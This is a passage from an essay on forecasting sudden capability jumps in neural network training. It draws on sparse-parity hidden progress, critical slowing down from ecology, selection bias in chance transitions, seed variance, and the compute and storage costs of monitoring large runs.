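The best theoretical case for early warning comes from sparse parities, a simple puzzle on which Barak and colleagues (2022) trained networks in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Each input has n bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k bits count.

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits. A network that has found two of the three correct bits still gets half the answers wrong, because the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1 when the third bit is unknown.

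If training were a blind search, in which the weights changed at random until they happened to select the right bits, the chance of success would be the same at every step. If the average wait were 10,000 steps, a network that had already trained for 50,000 would still need another 10,000 on average, and no measurement could improve the forecast.

Barak and colleagues show that even at the start of training, the gradient is larger for the weights of the relevant bits, the ones that determine the answer. For example, a neuron might add up 31 bits with equal positive weights and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the answer is the product of two of the bits and the network's output is still close to zero, the gradient on those two bits' weights, averaged over all inputs, is 29 times as large as on any other weight. With four relevant bits, the ratio falls to 9 and the useful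 gradients are 29 times weaker, so the difference takes much longer to stand out from the noise of individual batches.

Training strengthens the right weights a little at a time, but the loss barely moves until together they are strong enough to determine the answer. Barak and colleagues tracked this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. That distance grew while loss and accuracy stayed flat.

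Their definition of a progress measure requires more than gradual change. The measure must be computed from the state of training and help predict when the network will succeed. Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss also changed gradually, but they could not use it to predict the timing.

Barak and colleagues also found that the time to success depended mainly on the starting weights. Networks that began with the same weights but saw different examples succeeded at similar times. Much of the seemingly random variation in timing was therefore set before training began, and a forecaster could in principle predict it from those weights. Nobody seems to have shown that this is possible for language models.

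How far the weights have moved would be a poor warning sign in a language model, because they move as the model learns thousands of things at once, and also when it memorises. In the parity experiments, the network had only one thing to learn, so movement almost certainly meant it was learning that.

### Abilities built from parts

A forecaster may also be able to foresee an ability, such as induction, that needs several components if one of them forms first. This forecast is unreliable if the model can develop the ability in another way, or if the component also forms for unrelated reasons, as the previous-token head did in Howe's trap language.

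An ability that needs several components cannot appear until the last one forms. If it needs three and the first two form at steps 2,000 and 3,000, the third might form at step 4,000 or at step 40,000. An alarm on a later component predicts the date more precisely but leaves less time to act.

In one task from *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a network is given a row of cells and has to predict the next row, in which every cell is the parity of a few cells in the row before. A one-layer transformer learned the output cells one at a time, and the loss for each cell stayed on a long plateau before dropping suddenly. An observer could track the network's progress toward predicting whole rows correctly by counting the cells it had learned.

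This leaves the same problem for each cell, because each was itself a surprise. For one of them, the post shows two attention heads that went from spreading their attention widely to concentrating it on the relevant cells between steps 2,500 and 3,000. The loss dropped during the same steps, so the attention pattern would have been a nowcast. But each cell is a sparse parity, the same problem that Barak and colleagues studied, so the weights behind those heads had probably begun to move earlier. The post does not report how those weights moved, but measuring this would be an easy way to test whether hidden progress can give a longer warning than attention patterns.

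### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings of sudden change for much longer than machine learning researchers. A shallow lake, for instance, can stay clear for years while fertiliser runs into it, then quickly turn murky, because the plants that keep the water clear can compensate only up to a point.

Much of this research builds on work by Scheffer and colleagues (2009) on critical slowing down. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. A standard model of a system near a stable state shows what an observer would see:

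dX = −αX dt + σ dB

Here X is the distance from the stable state, α is the recovery rate, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances dB. The variance of X is σ²/(2α), and the correlation between two values a time Δt apart is exp(−αΔt). For σ = 3.5, this gives:

| Recovery rate α | Time to lose half of a disturbance | Variance | Correlation over 0.1 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
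| 1 | 0.69 | 6.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 31 | 0.98 |

α reaches zero at the tipping point, so an observer who knows nothing about the mechanism can watch for rising variance and autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own recent past).

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews evidence that the signals appeared in laboratory populations of yeast and cyanobacteria, and in a lake that researchers pushed towards a shift by adding a predator, while a neighbouring lake served as a control. In each case, the researchers had good reason to expect a tipping point of the right kind.

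Other sudden shifts happen without any slowing down beforehand. In one model of a food chain, a small increase in environmental noise drives the top predator to extinction, but neither the variance nor the skew of any population changes first. In another model, the variance falls before the collapse. The signals can also appear without a sudden shift, for instance when a population responds smoothly to increasing predation. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never shift suddenly.

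Even a true tipping point may give no warning in the data an observer collects. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) show this with simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. In a model with juveniles, adults and predators, warning signals appeared only when random disturbances affected the juveniles alone, and then only in the number of juveniles, so an ecologist who counted only the adults would have missed them.

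Field results are not encouraging either. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reached the conclusion in its title even though lakes are a textbook example of systems with tipping points. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that simulation studies assess warning signals after the fact, whereas a conservation manager does not know whether the population is about to crash. The manager also has no agreed rule for how large a change in the signal is worrying, and a team monitoring a training run has the same problem.

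Only part of this theory carries over to neural networks, because it describes a system at rest whose surroundings slowly get worse. A network in training is not at rest, and its fluctuations depend on the batch size and the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate usually makes the weights fluctuate less, which could hide a rise in variance. The ratio in *Feature Lottery?* comes from a tipping-point calculation, but it passed its critical value long before the network generalised, so slowing down at that point could not have shown when the jump would happen.

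Disturbing a lake to measure its recovery can be risky or impossible, but a training team can copy a checkpoint, nudge the copy's weights, continue training, and measure how quickly the copy returns to the original's path. This would test recovery directly instead of inferring it from fluctuations. Nobody seems to have tried it as a way to forecast a new ability. The work of Boerlijst and colleagues suggests that the direction of the nudge would matter a great deal.

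### Jumps caused by chance

Some systems jump to a new state because of a series of random disturbances, even though their surroundings have not changed. Their recovery rate stays the same before the jump, so there is no slowdown to detect.

Looking only at systems that jumped can create the appearance of a warning. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept the environment constant, so that only chance could cause a collapse, and selected 266 populations that had collapsed. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise in these populations before the collapse, as they would before a true tipping point.

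In the prosecutor's fallacy, a prosecutor confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. A researcher who finds a signal before most collapses makes a similar mistake by concluding that a collapse is likely after most signals.

Another ecologist, John Drake, suggested using the pattern to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) with simulations of the equation above, which has only one stable state, so it cannot collapse into another. They used α = 5 and σ = 3.5 and selected the series in which X fell to −4, about 3.6 standard deviations below its average. The same rising pattern appeared, because it occurs in any large excursion, whether or not a lasting change follows.

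Such excursions are also too fast to give much notice. The average wait for one of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), but its duration grows only as log(L/σ). Going from L = 2σ to L = 3σ makes the wait about 150 times as long but the excursion only 1.6 times as long. A warning that starts with the excursion therefore detects the change as it happens rather than forecasting it.

The same selection bias applies to neural networks. Most studies of grokking and induction start with networks that made the jump. If a random fluctuation in some internal quantity helped start the jump, that fluctuation will show up in the records of all these networks, while equally large fluctuations that didn't lead to a jump are in runs that nobody analysed. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replication, which is hard for lakes and coral reefs but easy for small networks.

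A team could test separately whether chance plays the same part during training by taking a checkpoint from before the jump and continuing to train several copies, each with the data in a different order. If the copies jump at very different times, no signal calculated from the checkpoint can predict the timing precisely. If they all jump at about the same time, the checkpoint does contain the information needed for a prediction, and the team has only to find a way to extract it. Repeating the test with earlier and earlier checkpoints would show how far ahead a warning could come at best.

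Barak and colleagues in effect ran such a test at step zero by training networks from shared starting weights, and the result supports forecasting. Their experiments used sparse parities, a very clean problem, so the result may not hold for language models.

### Abilities that some seeds never gain

A network's accuracy can depend a lot on the random seed chosen before training begins. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their seeds. At many sizes, the networks fell into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group.

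The shape of a single curve across model sizes therefore depends partly on chance. Two neighbouring points from the same group look like steady improvement, while a low point followed by a high one looks like a sudden breakthrough. Zhao and colleagues produced both kinds of curve on the same task by changing the seed.

The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the probability of success, measured as the share of networks above 20 percent accuracy, mostly rose gradually. The exception was at the minimum size needed to learn the task, three layers or two attention heads, where successes first appeared quite suddenly. Below that size, a forecaster could not have discovered that success was possible by running more seeds, however many.

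The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens. But in their experiments with partly reset language models, the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so a team that saw only that loss could hardly have told which networks had succeeded.

Networks split even more clearly on a grammar task, in which they had to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" The other moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Of 80 six-layer networks, most followed the correct rule on every test sentence, and some never did. Most three-layer networks scored about 70 percent because they had not learned either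 rule consistently.

Before a run, a forecaster can use such results to give only a probability. If 70 percent of comparable seeds succeeded, the forecast for a new seed is a 70 percent chance of success, and a single failure does not prove that forecast wrong. The estimate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points with 80 seeds and about 14 with 10.

During the run, an internal signal can indicate whether the network is likely to succeed. Suppose that by step 5,000 the signal has appeared in 90 percent of the runs that will succeed and 20 percent of those that will fail. If the team sees the signal by then, the probability of success rises from 70 to 91 percent. If not, the probability falls to 23 percent. A signal equally common in both groups would leave the forecast at 70 percent, however early it appeared.

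Results from the Pythia models suggest that language models trained on ordinary text behave similarly. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* tested 10 seeds at several sizes on the copying task. Some models learned it early, some late and some never. Larger models succeeded more often and, on average, sooner. The post suggests that each attention head is a separate chance to find the right pattern, so larger models have more chances. In a synthetic task, adding heads did help more than making each head bigger.

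Other measurements of the same model family show far less variation. Michaelov and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that models assigned to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. The patterns were almost identical across Pythia seeds for most of training. In their own smaller models, the correlation was at least 0.93 from step 80 on, even between different architectures. The frequency of words and short word sequences, together with similarity of meaning, explained up to 98 percent of the variation in these log-probabilities.

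The two results are compatible because copying a string of numbers affects very few words in ordinary text, so models can agree almost perfectly on average and still differ completely on this ability. Success in forecasting a model's average behaviour is therefore weak evidence that one can forecast a particular jump.

### What makes a large run harder

The developer of a very large model usually has only one training run, with no others of that size to use for setting a threshold or counting false alarms. Zhao and colleagues used a substitute that takes less compute: they partly reset language models and retrained 80 copies on each mixture of data. On the mixture where some copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded and others failed, copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above chance.

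These copies could provide negative runs, although Zhao and colleagues did not use them to test an alarm. However, their lower layers keep what they learned the first time, so a signal that works while a model relearns how to answer an exam may fail while a model learns something new. Copies that branch off from an unfinished run would be more realistic but would take a lot of compute. Ten copies that each train for 5 percent of the run would use half as much compute as the run itself.

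Forecasting is also limited because nobody can define the event for an ability that nobody has thought of. General measures such as RankMe do not need a named ability, but their changes are hard to interpret. POLCA's groups may reveal an ability that no benchmark covers, but only after the run is complete. More modestly, such methods could be used to start a broad set of tests whenever something unusual changes inside the network. No study seems to have measured how often this would catch a new ability or how many useless tests it would trigger.

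Even if the team knows which ability to expect, it may not know the precursor. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* describes a fairly systematic way to look for one. The researchers took each head's attention pattern from a checkpoint after the jump, inserted it into the model from before the jump, and measured how much the probability of the correct token increased. On the copying task, the patterns of just two heads recovered most of the improvement.

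The method needs a checkpoint that already has the ability, so it cannot find the precursor of an ability that no model has yet shown. Boerlijst and colleagues describe the same difficulty in ecology, where the knowledge needed to predict a collapse often comes only after it. Fine-tuning might help, because Snell and colleagues showed that it brings out some abilities in weaker models. A team could look for the responsible heads in a fine-tuned small model and then track similar heads in the large run. This combination appears to be untested, and the large model might use different heads.

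Developers may also change the settings during a run, for example by lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batches or switching to better data, and this can make the forecast wrong. In the earlier example of Howe's rule, an alarm at step 5,000 predicts the event near step 5,950, and no later than 6,800. Suppose the developer halves the learning rate at step 5,200. If the remaining 750 steps now take 2.27 times as long, as the gap did in Howe's experiments, the event will come at about step 6,900, outside the range. His published tests varied the settings between runs, but not between the alarm and the event. To reduce the error, a team could put small models through the same changes at the same relative points and recalibrate the forecast.

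Teams can measure simple signals frequently with little extra compute. Running a token through a model takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it. Testing a model on a million tokens at each of 10,000 points in a run of 10 trillion tokens would therefore add about 0.03 percent to the training compute. More elaborate signals can require too much compute to measure this often. Billa estimated the local learning coefficient with 500 small steps at every checkpoint, which would come to 5 million steps at 10,000 checkpoints.

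Storage is more of a problem. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, and 10,000 copies take up 2 petabytes. The team can calculate the signals during training and keep only the results, but then it cannot measure other signals later. As a compromise, it could keep the most recent checkpoints and delete them if no alarm goes off. Measuring less often would save both compute and storage, but an alarm could then be late by up to the interval between measurements. Boettiger and Hastings make a similar point about rapid excursions, which show up only if the observer samples often enough.

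Finally, a model may gain an ability during training but show it only after fine-tuning or with a better prompt. Its ordinary test scores then show no jump for an internal signal to predict, and the date assigned to the ability depends on how hard the team tried to bring it out. The team could help by using a fixed procedure, such as fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint on the same 500 examples and dating the ability to the first checkpoint whose copy passes the test. Snell and colleagues did something similar to predict when an ability would appear in stronger models, but did not compare the results with internal signals. No such procedure can account for prompting methods invented after the model's release, so a developer would need to retest old checkpoints whenever a much better method appears.
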